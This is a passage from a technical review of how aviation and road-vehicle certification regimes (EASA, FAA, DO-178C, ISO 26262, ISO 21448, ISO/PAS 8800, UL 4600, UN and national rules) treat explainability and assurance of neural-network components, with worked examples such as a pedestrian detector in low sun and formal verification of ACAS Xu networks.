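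Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that in vehicles and many other machines, it is hard to build a guard that perceives its surroundings without machine learning, and that developers therefore still have to assure learned components to some degree.

The guard might then be a second neural network that differs from the first. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov write that how much this diversity helps depends mainly on how correlated the two systems' failures are. They cite as a warning the 2003 North American blackout, in which the backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

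Suppose each network misses 7% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%, of the time. Now suppose that one pedestrian in ten wears dark clothes at dusk, and that each network misses 52% of these people and 2% of everyone else. Each network still misses 7% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the share of pedestrians missed by both is:

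0.1 × 0.52² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 2.7%

This is more than five times the share expected if the networks missed people independently. The developers can measure the actual share by counting the people both networks miss in tests, but the count applies only to the tested conditions. To argue that the networks won't fail together in fog, the developers would need to know whether both rely on the same cues, so the argument again depends on how the networks work.

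Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using explanations as outputs that other software can check. For example, the detector could report a pedestrian 12 m ahead at the left edge of the path, and the other software could check the laser scanner's data for something solid there. This would catch many cases of ghost braking. It wouldn't catch a missed pedestrian, because the detector would have reported nothing to check.

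## Explainability in aviation certification

Developers of airborne software follow DO-178C and do not usually have to write a safety argument of this kind. DO-178C sets objectives for software at five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, level C has 62 and level D has 26. The developers of a neural network need to know which objectives for its level the network can meet.

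### What a neural network defeats in DO-178C

Many of the objectives concern how people work. Developers have to write plans, review each other's documents and keep every version under control. They must also test every requirement and measure structural coverage, the proportion of the program that those tests run. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also take every decision both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program gives an alert when another aircraft is both near and closing, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, and two in which only one of them is false.

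Developers can still meet most of these objectives with a neural network. It runs as ordinary software, mostly multiplications and additions, and they can trace the code to a description of the network's layers and weights. But they cannot trace the weights to a requirement, and Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that a single test case can reach full coverage. The objectives meant to reveal unintended behaviour are therefore ineffective for neural networks.

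At level D, where a failure would have only minor effects, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or tests of low-level requirements. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* therefore concludes that developers can meet all the existing objectives for a machine-learning system at this level, given some assumptions about how they train it. Developers need a new approach for systems at level C and above.

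Two groups described this gap in 2021. The DEEL Certification Workgroup, made up of researchers and companies from the aerospace, rail and car industries, treated explainability as a separate challenge in its white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* and considered which users need explanations. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, by the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, compared existing standards with how people develop machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

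### Learning assurance comes first

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, the basis of its current rulemaking. The paper replaces the missing trace with learning assurance, the planned activities that show developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must show that the trained network meets its requirements, performs well on unseen data and withstands disturbances.

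One objective asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the network could perform on new data. The simplest such limit uses n independent test images that played no part in training. At 95% confidence, the true miss rate exceeds the measured one by no more than:

√(ln 20 / 2n)

If a network misses 5% of the aircraft in 10,000 test images, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, so its true miss rate is below about 6.2%. This calculation doesn't require explaining the network. But the limit holds only if the test images resemble what the network will see in flight and are independent of each other, which consecutive frames from one video are not.

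EASA describes explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system, but treats learning assurance as a prerequisite for it. This order makes sense because even a perfect explanation of a network would not justify approving it if it missed half of all aircraft.

EASA also lets applicants choose how to explain a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps and rule extraction, which approximates a network with readable rules, only as examples. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods to use for EASA's objectives. An applicant who submits a heat map therefore has to argue that the method suits the purpose.

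An older rule on qualifying tools may matter as much. Under DO-178C, developers who use a tool to replace or reduce a required check, without verifying its output, must qualify the tool by showing that it is fit for that use. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA applies the same principle to AI-based tools. If developers offered a SHAP ranking as proof that a network ignores some feature, a certifier could reasonably ask them to qualify the SHAP software. That would be difficult, given how easily Slack and colleagues got misleading results from it. Developers would not need to qualify the software if they used the ranking only to decide what to test next, because the test results would be the evidence.

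### Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

The Swiss start-up Daedalean has developed a cockpit application that illustrates EASA's objectives well. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* describes how the application's neural network looks for hazards such as birds and helicopters in camera images to assist the single pilot of a small aircraft.

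EASA separates the explanations such a pilot needs in flight from those that other people need before or after it. Nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover the other people:

| Objectives | What the applicant has to do | Possible result for a traffic detector |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and EXP-02 | Identify who needs explanations, apart from end users, and what they need | An engineer needs to know why the detector missed a glider |
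| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that meet those needs | Heat maps of missed gliders, or tests on edited images |
| EXP-04 | Indicate how much confidence the output deserves | "Aircraft, 90%" |
| EXP-05 to EXP-07 | Monitor the inputs, outputs and confidence against specified limits | A warning that the light is outside the conditions the developers specified |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09 | Record the monitoring results and the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards | A log of images, detections and the pilot's responses |

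Only EXP-03 deals with explanation methods as most researchers understand them. Six of the nine objectives cover confidence figures, monitoring and recording, none of which gives a reason for the network's output. An applicant could therefore meet many of EASA's explainability objectives without computing a heat map.

These other outputs can still be good evidence, because developers can check them against reality. About nine in ten of the detections that the system marks as 90% certain should be real aircraft, and developers can test whether they are. Passing this test supports the claim that the confidence figures are reliable, but does not explain how the system produces them. The result may also not hold in new conditions, since figures that were accurate over summer fields may be wrong over snow.

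Input monitoring is meant to deal with that problem. A monitor compares the conditions of each flight with the operational design domain, EASA's term for the conditions in which the learned part has to work. It has to check combinations of variables as well as the range of each one. For example, the developers may have flown at low sun angles and over water, but never both at once, when the glare is worst. A monitor that checked only ranges would accept this combination. Even a monitor that checks combinations is limited to the variables that someone thought to include.

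EASA hopes that explanations for engineers will help establish causal relationships between a model's inputs and outputs, and reveal areas where the model performs poorly. A ranking of features cannot establish causes by itself, but EXP-03 lets applicants choose their method, so they could use experiments with edited images instead.

### Explanations for pilots

In flight, explanations have to help someone who is busy and may have only seconds to act. EASA's objectives for operational explainability cover five attributes. Suppose the traffic system advises a left turn and adds "aircraft ahead to the right, same height, closing":

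- **Understandability:** the pilot can take in the message without misreading it.
- **Relevance:** the message helps the pilot judge whether a left turn is appropriate. A list of influential pixels would not.
- **Level of abstraction:** the amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the pilot's expertise.
- **Timeliness:** the message arrives early enough to use, and further detail can wait until the pilot asks for it.
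- **Validity:** the message is correct about what led to the advice.

Developers can test the first four with pilots in a simulator. Validity is harder to test, because pilots cannot see whether the message reflects what the network reacted to. If the network reacted to a smudge on the lens and the software attached the message to a real aircraft nearby, a pilot would find the explanation clear, relevant and prompt, even though it was wrong.

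What the pilot needs also depends on who makes the decision. EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, and the traffic system could in principle be built for any level:

| Level | What the traffic system does | What the end user needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Marks other aircraft on a screen | What the marks mean and how reliable they are |
| 1B | Suggests a turn, which the pilot may make | Why this turn is better than flying on |
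| 2A and 2B | Turns the aircraft, while the pilot can override it | What it is doing and why, in time to stop it |
| 3A | Turns the aircraft under remote supervision | Why it needs attention, for someone who may not have been following |
| 3B | Flies without human supervision | Nothing, because no end user is involved |

The need for explanations during flight grows as the system begins to advise and act, then disappears when nobody is there to receive them, though certifiers and investigators still need them. At Level 3B, no pilot can catch the system's mistakes, so people must rely on what they established before the flight and what they can learn from the recordings afterwards.

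### When nobody can explain the network

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, considers black-box systems unsuitable. EASA's framework, by contrast, accepts that applicants may not be able to open the black box far enough to meet every objective, in which case EASA asks them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

Under Issue 02, EASA will also initially not accept learned components that include parts at level A or B, where failures could be catastrophic or hazardous. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, it accepts only level D. Applicants may not assign a lower level to the learned part because of the system around it.

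The pilots' position is partly convincing, since a pilot remains accountable for the flight at Levels 1 and 2 and cannot easily weigh advice that comes without reasons. But pilots already depend on conventional software that they could not explain. Engineers can explain that software, whereas perhaps nobody can explain a neural network. EASA in effect accepts this as long as the possible harm is small. For now, passengers are therefore protected mainly by the restriction of neural networks to less critical functions, and much less by the quality of the explanations.

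### EASA's proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first step from guidance to rules. The notice proposes detailed specifications that apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. The relevant part of the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it does not require anyone to reconstruct a network's internal reasoning.

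Explainability remains part of the proposed framework, alongside technical robustness, human oversight and risk mitigation. The framework covers Levels 1 and 2 in every aviation sector. EASA also presented a plan to move one of its ethics objectives, about interaction with AI, into the explainability group, which would broaden a category that already included monitors and recorders.

On 3 June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. The public had until 12 August to comment. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous commentary on the opening chapters, describes several points that bear on explanation:

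- Proposed Issue 03 keeps the division between explanations for end users and explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators.
- It uses the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers who cannot link an output to a rule can at least show that it occurred within the conditions they declared.
- At Level 3, an independent system may take over the role of the watchful human.
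- A system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, within limits.

A domain check is a weak substitute for a trace. A trace connects a system's behaviour to a reason that someone can dispute, whereas a domain check only establishes that the system was operating in conditions its developers expected. A traffic detector can miss a glider on a clear day, well inside its declared conditions. The domain check therefore supports a safety claim only together with evidence of how well the detector performs inside those conditions.

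Machine oversight also changes what counts as a useful explanation. An automatic supervisor would need outputs, such as the position and speed of a detected aircraft, that it can compare with other data. A heat map or a sentence written for a pilot would be of little use to it.

The rules are still incomplete. In *Navigating the Runway*, the trade publisher Halldale reported that EASA had told it a second notice would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. These range from pilot licensing to aerodromes, according to EASA's terms of reference. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the agency planned the second notice for 2026. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent work included the first notice and Proposed Issue 03 but no second notice. In the meantime, EASA deals with applicants individually and bases special conditions on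 the Concept Paper's objectives.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual projects instead. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate, and begins with simple functions whose failure would do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The first approvals will cover only learned systems. When an unusual design needs its own way of showing compliance, the FAA and the applicant record their agreement in an issue paper.

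The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants will have to show that a system's decisions can be traced to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. Overseeing a system is different from understanding it, because a pilot can check its results without knowing how it produced them.

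In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six characteristics for which it expects applicants to define requirements and provide evidence: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. Explainability is not one of them. The closest is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Gradient heat maps plot this quantity, but the FAA would treat it as a measurement with a limit to meet, so no one would have to interpret a heat map.

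In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a speaker describing an application by the avionics company Collins Aerospace similarly argued that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. He added that pilots do not care whether it contains a neural network. This view is reasonable where engineers can specify and test the behaviour thoroughly, but less convincing for a camera system that will encounter scenes nobody has described.

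The FAA is also exploring structured arguments. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply an approach called Overarching Properties to a system that uses AI to align an aircraft with the runway. The developer argues for three properties instead of meeting a long list of objectives. The specification must capture what people want, the system must meet the specification, and anything extra in the system must do no unacceptable harm. The third property is difficult to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that are not needed to meet the specification.

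SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that both authorities could accept. Their presentation of the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first edition limited to networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. It covers aircraft functions up to level C. For air traffic control, the draft excludes only the most critical software level, while EASA's Issue 02 initially excludes the two most critical.

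The draft organises development as a W made of two Vs. The first covers the network's requirements, data, training and verification, and the second covers its conversion into software and hardware for the aircraft. The second V matters because developers train networks on powerful computers and then adapt them to smaller ones, which may change the networks' behaviour. An explanation computed on the original network may therefore be wrong for the version installed on the aircraft.

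The first edition of the standard does not cover human factors, so it will not specify what a pilot should see. A separate group has begun work on human factors. The presentation also treats machine learning safety as a matter of meeting set performance thresholds. The FAA still worries that the standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network.

The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Until the committee publishes it, there will be no agreed international standard for airborne software built with machine learning.

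### Collision avoidance without an explanation

In a few cases, engineers can give a certifier the table a system uses to choose its actions, which is stronger evidence than an explanation. ACAS X is a family of systems designed to succeed TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers model beforehand how two aircraft might move, score every possible piece of advice in each situation and store the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and gives the advice with the best score.

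An early table for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, took up more than 2 GB, which was too large for typical aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together they take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

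Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove that the networks never give certain kinds of bad advice. One requirement was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Their method works as follows:

1. The engineer describes the situation with limits on the inputs, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
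2. The engineer adds the failure as a further condition: "clear of conflict" has the best score.
3. The solver represents each of the network's 300 internal units exactly. A unit either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged, and once the solver has fixed which of these each unit does, the whole network reduces to linear equations.
4. The solver searches for inputs that satisfy all the conditions. If it shows that there are none, the network cannot fail anywhere within those limits.

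There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to fix the units, too many to try one by one, so the solver rules out large groups of them together. Katz and colleagues proved the requirement for all 42 networks on which they tried it. For some other requirements, the solver ran out of time on some networks or found inputs that violated the requirement.

Such a proof is much stronger evidence than a test or a heat map, because no correct proof can exist for a network that breaks the requirement. The proof covers every input within the limits, so the certifier does not need to know why the network gives good advice in this situation.

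The proof covers only that requirement and those limits. It assumes that the sensors report the other aircraft correctly and that arithmetic is exact. An aircraft's computer rounds its numbers, so the developers have to show separately that rounding cannot change the result. Good advice at one moment also does not guarantee that a sequence of advice keeps two aircraft apart.

Where the solver cannot finish, the developers could use the networks only in situations covered by a proof and keep the original table for the rest. If those remaining situations took up 1% of a 2 GB table, the aircraft would need about 20 MB to store them, plus 3 MB for the networks. The certifier could then rely on proofs for the networks and on conventional evidence for the table and the software that switches between the two.

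An explanation could still help the developers find out why a network broke a requirement, but the argument for safety would not depend on it.

This approach works because the five inputs have clear meanings and the table supplies the right answers. Daedalean's detector has neither advantage. Nobody can define limits on pixel values that include every glider and exclude every cloud, so nobody can state the requirement in a form that a solver could prove. Engineers can prove narrower properties of image networks, such as that small changes in brightness do not alter the result for a particular photograph, but the proof does not cover other photographs. Explanations could therefore be most useful for perception, where they are also hardest to check. The ACAS Xu networks remain research prototypes, and the standard versions of ACAS X use tables.

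### Whether anyone has certified a learned function

A Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude has made the clearest progress towards certification. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose the function as a trial because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, and because a failure would have minor effects, which puts it at level D.

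Collins described the network's design, its intended conditions, its training data and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the FAA approved an issue paper setting out how the company can show compliance. The FAA did not relax the level of assurance, even though the network was only one part of a larger system. The evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe consists of documentation and measured performance, with no post-hoc explanation. As with ACAS Xu, engineers can compare the network with an existing algorithm, which makes explanations less necessary.

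Certification requires more than an agreed method of showing compliance, and it is unclear whether any learned function in an aircraft has been certified yet. Warwick reported that Daedalean expected certification by early 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. In September 2026, EASA still described AI assistance for aircrew as an application that people were exploring, and mentioned no approved product.

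## Explainability in road-vehicle standards and approval

While aircraft makers wait for a first certified neural network, driverless taxis that depend on neural networks already carry passengers in several American cities, though no authority certified those networks. Vehicle manufacturers rely instead on technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Even voluntary standards matter because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, manufacturers are typically expected under product laws to keep up with the state of the art.

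Most of what the car industry has written about explainability is informative text, the part of a standard that offers background, examples and advice. Developers can ignore it and still claim to conform to the standard. They only have to meet the requirements in the normative text.

### Broken parts and working parts that fail

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the three main documents. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. Developers imagine a malfunction, such as the shuttle's camera freezing, and rate how badly it could hurt someone (severity, S0 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where it would matter (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it would be to avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, the strictest. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and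 colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the table of levels. If neither severity nor controllability is zero, it amounts to adding up the three numbers:

S + E + C = 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D

Lower totals fall under QM (quality management), for which ordinary quality controls are enough. The frozen camera could lead to a death (S3), people cross the campus roads all day (E4), and the shuttle has no driver to step in (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the shuttle's protection against a frozen camera has to meet level D.

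ISO 21448 covers harm that a system causes even though nothing in it has broken. Such harm can occur when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency, which is either a limit on what the system can do or a gap in its specification. Developers set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and divide it into validation targets they can measure in tests.

The two standards can lead to different conclusions about the same component. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on roads that perception software judges suitable. Under ISO 26262 they rated unintended activation as QM, because the driver remains responsible for the car. But they had rated severity and controllability at 2 each, and ISO 21448 calls for a closer look at the remaining risk when these ratings are above zero. They then traced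 the hazard to a possible learning problem in the perception software. A developer who stopped at the QM rating would have had no reason to ask why the software misjudged a road.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers learned components by extending the other two standards to AI in production vehicles. It contains few detailed requirements because ISO considers the applications too varied and the technology too changeable for more. Developers are to write an assurance argument for their own project instead. In the shuttle, the detector would fall under ISO/PAS 8800 and the hand-written braking software under ISO 26262.

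ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle. Nolte and colleagues criticise this exclusion because the document gives developers no method for connecting the vehicle's hazards to the network's performance figures, which they have to do.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

Clause 6.7.1 describes how a learned component fails. A triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, which produces an AI error that can spread through the rest of the AI system. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, clauses 13.3.1 to 13.3.3 require a safety analysis that identifies the errors, faults and insufficiencies in this chain. Developers who claim conformity therefore have to explain how their network could fail.

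Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, describe analysts who start from a failed test and look for the cause in the requirements, the data or the design of the model. The analysts do not have to use an explanation method for this. The techniques the paper lists include fault trees, which engineers have drawn for decades. The paper also mentions explainability techniques, but as one of seven ways to test a network.

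The demands of clause 13.3 depend on what "cause" means. The 19 criteria of Priyadershi and colleagues are based on Pearl's strict sense, but engineers also use the word for any well-reasoned account. The looser sense seems more natural in a document for safety engineers. They would still need to give evidence, because a fault tree branch that lists poor training data as the cause of missed pedestrians is a causal claim and may be wrong.

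Annex D lists explainability as one of the safety-related properties of an AI system. The annex takes up about two of the document's 172 pages and, like all eight annexes, is informative. It is linked to the binding text through Clause 9, which covers deriving safety requirements. The simulation company Ansys explains that developers determine at this point whether properties such as explainability apply. A developer can therefore leave out an explainability requirement for the detector if they can defend that decision.

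| Part of ISO/PAS 8800 | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 6.7.1 | The chain from triggering condition to AI error | A definition, which clause 13.3 makes binding |
| Clause 9 | How to derive safety requirements | Normative, but developers judge whether explainability applies |
| Clause 13.3 | A safety analysis that identifies errors, faults and insufficiencies | Normative |
| Annex D | Explainability as a safety-related property | Informative |
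| Annex G | Heat maps and interpretable features | Informative |

Annex G of ISO's final draft lists heat maps, along with robust learning and data augmentation, among the measures developers can take during training, which is when practitioners have found heat maps most useful. If developers offered heat maps as evidence of safety, an assessor could cite Clause 15, on confidence in software tools, and ask why the software that produced them should be trusted. EASA's rule on qualifying tools creates the same difficulty in aviation.

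This treatment may change. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, although it has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it.

Pavlitska and colleagues went further than ISO/PAS 8800 by treating a lack of explainability as the starting point of a hazard analysis under ISO 26262. The hazard they identified is that engineers cannot validate or debug the network, so its failure modes stay hidden until the vehicle is in use. They admit that a lack of explainability is "not directly hazardous". Severity and exposure are hard to rate because a detector that nobody understands harms no one if it never misses a person. A lack of explainability fits better in an assurance case, as a defeater of the claim that developers have found the important faults.

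An explanation can also create a hazard if the vehicle has to produce it before acting. Alpamayo-R1 takes 70 milliseconds to write a reasoning trace, and a car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) sets out a safety argument for a vehicle whose language model delays the steering. It concludes that the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models.

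### Low sun and a missed pedestrian

Suppose the shuttle drives west into a low sun on winter afternoons. Glare washes out the camera image, and the detector misses a woman crossing the road.

Under ISO 26262, the developers first need to know whether anything was broken. If the camera's exposure control failed, a fault caused the washed-out image, and they need evidence that the shuttle detects such faults and stops. If the camera worked as designed and the sun was too bright, ISO 21448 applies.

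Low sun is then a triggering condition. The developers have to identify it, estimate how often the shuttle will meet it, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose their acceptance criterion allows one failure to brake for a pedestrian per 100,000 operating hours. They allot a quarter of this to low sun, which the shuttle faces for 4% of its hours. (These figures are invented.) The highest acceptable failure rate during those hours is:

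0.25 × (1/100,000) / 0.04 = 1/16,000 per hour

To show this with 95% confidence, they need 48,000 hours (three times 16,000) of driving into low sun without a failure. One shuttle might face half an hour of low sun a day, so it would need about 260 years to collect those hours. The developers will have to use simulated glare or staged tests instead, and argue that the detector responds to these as it does to the real sun. Evidence that it fails for the same reason in the tests as on the road would strengthen this argument considerably.

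ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to look for that reason. They might propose this chain:

1. The low sun shines into the camera. This is the triggering condition.
2. The training images included few people with the sun behind them. This is the functional insufficiency.
3. The pedestrian score falls from 0.9 to 0.4. This is the AI error.
4. The woman is missing from the list of objects, so the braking software does nothing.

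Logs and tests can confirm everything here except the second step. A heat map might suggest it, for instance by showing that the detector responds to a lamp post rather than to the woman's faint outline. To test it, the developers could retrain the detector with more images of people against the sun and change nothing else. If the detector then finds most of the people it used to miss, the training data was at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the glare may have erased the woman from the image before it reached the network. In that case more training wouldn't help, and the shuttle would need a different sensor or have to stop running at those hours.

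| Document | Question | Evidence due | Explanation that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Did a part fail? | The ASIL rating, and tests showing that the shuttle detects camera faults | Few, since conventional diagnosis is enough |
| ISO 21448 | Can the shuttle fail in low sun when every part works? | Low sun listed as a triggering condition, an acceptance criterion, and test results that meet the validation target | Tests on images with glare added or removed |
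| ISO/PAS 8800 | What in the detector makes it fail? | A safety analysis naming the error and the insufficiency, new data requirements, and tests of the retrained detector | The training images that contributed most to the miss, and retraining experiments |

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the safety case for an autonomous vehicle. According to Wagner and Carlan, whose company helped to write it, the standard prompts developers with questions such as "Have you considered this?" and provides for independent assessment. Once vehicles are in service, developers must also use safety performance indicators to watch for signs that a claim in the safety case has become false. Some indicators count crashes and other harm, while others, such as the rate of perception failures, can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

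For the shuttle, an indicator could count how often the laser scanner detects a person-sized object that the camera missed in low sun. If the count exceeds its limit, the claim that the detector works in low sun is probably false, and the operator may have to stop the fleet until engineers find the cause.

This description does not require a vehicle to give reasons for each decision. The claims and indicators concern the behaviour of the whole fleet. Engineers need to explain particular failures once an indicator passes its limit, but they can do so afterwards, by any method that works.

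ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole. According to ISO, Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems, so it should use the same chain of causes and also treat explainability as optional. A certifier would therefore have little basis for demanding an explanation of every braking decision.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries that use self-certification, such as the United States. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country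 only once that country writes it into its own law. Countries have six months to object to a new UN Regulation, so no vehicle can have been approved under this one yet.

The proposed Global Technical Regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case showing that the driving system can perform the whole driving task. After launch, they must monitor the vehicles and report to the authorities. The vehicles must also record data about their driving.

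According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the draft rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise notes that the draft prescribes no single performance metric.

A manufacturer could therefore include explanations in its safety case, but the elements GlobalAutoRegs lists do not include an account of individual decisions. Because there is no pass mark, much also depends on how well each authority can judge an argument. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

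### Approval in Europe, Britain and the United States

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the manufacturer documents its safety concept, risk analyses and tests. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, audits these documents and runs its own tests. As adopted, the Regulation covers only vehicles built in small series.

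Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, written to ensure that these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the detailed evidence requirements to later regulations, and the government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

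HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), written for the transport department with the University of York and others, recommended that manufacturers and operators of low-speed automated vehicles each submit a safety case report. For learned components, it mainly recommended audited training and test data, measurable performance targets and tests in the complete vehicle. An undetected pedestrian would count as a failure even if the person never stepped into the vehicle's path, so testers could find faults without waiting for a near-collision.

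The study also opposed approving a vehicle for Milton Keynes if its developers had tested it only in Greenwich and Coventry. HORIBA MIRA preferred tests on the actual route, which is sensible while explanations are too incomplete to support conclusions about untested roads.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards that mostly cover equipment and crash protection, not how well a vehicle drives itself. The federal regulator requires reports of certain crashes and can demand more information in a defect investigation. California also has a permit system, and in April 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring applicants to submit a safety case as well.

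| Rules | What the authority receives before launch | What it receives afterwards | Who checks before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | A safety case and test results | Monitoring results and incident reports | The approval authority, in countries with type approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A documented safety concept and test results | Reports on safety in service | The approval authority or its technical service |
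| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally, in a form still to be settled | Information that the authority demands, including after incidents | The government |
| US federal | No safety case for the driving system | Crash reports, and more during an investigation | Nobody outside the company |
| California | A permit application with details of testing, and a safety case under the 2025 proposal | Crash and performance reports | The Department of Motor Vehicles |

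None of these regimes has a general requirement that the network's individual decisions be explained for approval. Authorities can instead examine other material, mainly arguments, tests and records of what happened.

### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

An AI safety component of a vehicle can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which would normally make it subject to the Act's logging and transparency requirements. But Article 2 excludes products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act. The Act instead amends those laws to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules about AI safety components.

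The Act therefore does not directly require a car maker to make a pedestrian detector interpretable. Pavlitska and colleagues describe the Act as mandating transparency in uses such as automated driving, but it does so only indirectly.

Nolte and colleagues also object to the Act's definition of AI, which they consider so broad that any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules might qualify. ISO/PAS 8800 has a narrower definition, limited to models that human knowledge does not completely define. Under that definition, the shuttle's detector is AI but its braking software is not. The Act's introductory text supports the same distinction, since it excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

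### A case written to persuade

Most of these regimes depend on an argument made by the company seeking approval. UL 4600 defines a safety case as an argument that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid", but an argument can be compelling without being valid. Wagner and Carlan, who favour safety cases, write that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk.

A flawed safety case has had fatal consequences in aviation. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and so missed the danger.

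Explanations give a developer more ways to persuade a certifier. The shuttle's developers could generate a thousand heat maps and show only the twenty that look best, without falsifying any. They might not notice their own bias, because they would see maps that highlight pedestrians as successes and dismiss the rest as faults in the heat-map method.

The usual reply is that someone independent should review the case. Skoglund and colleagues show what such a review can involve for a network that estimates the charge left in an electric car's battery, where a wrong estimate could lead to overheating. They assessed the quality of the training data and whether it stays valid as conditions change, and they disturbed the sensor inputs to see how the network responded. Tests like these give a reviewer evidence that the developer did not select.

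Having an independent adviser is not enough on its own, since the Nimrod safety case had one and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser too. HORIBA MIRA proposes that the regulator read a report on the safety case, because the full case may be too large to examine. Britain's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, which should deter people from lying about safety but not from being sincerely too optimistic about it.

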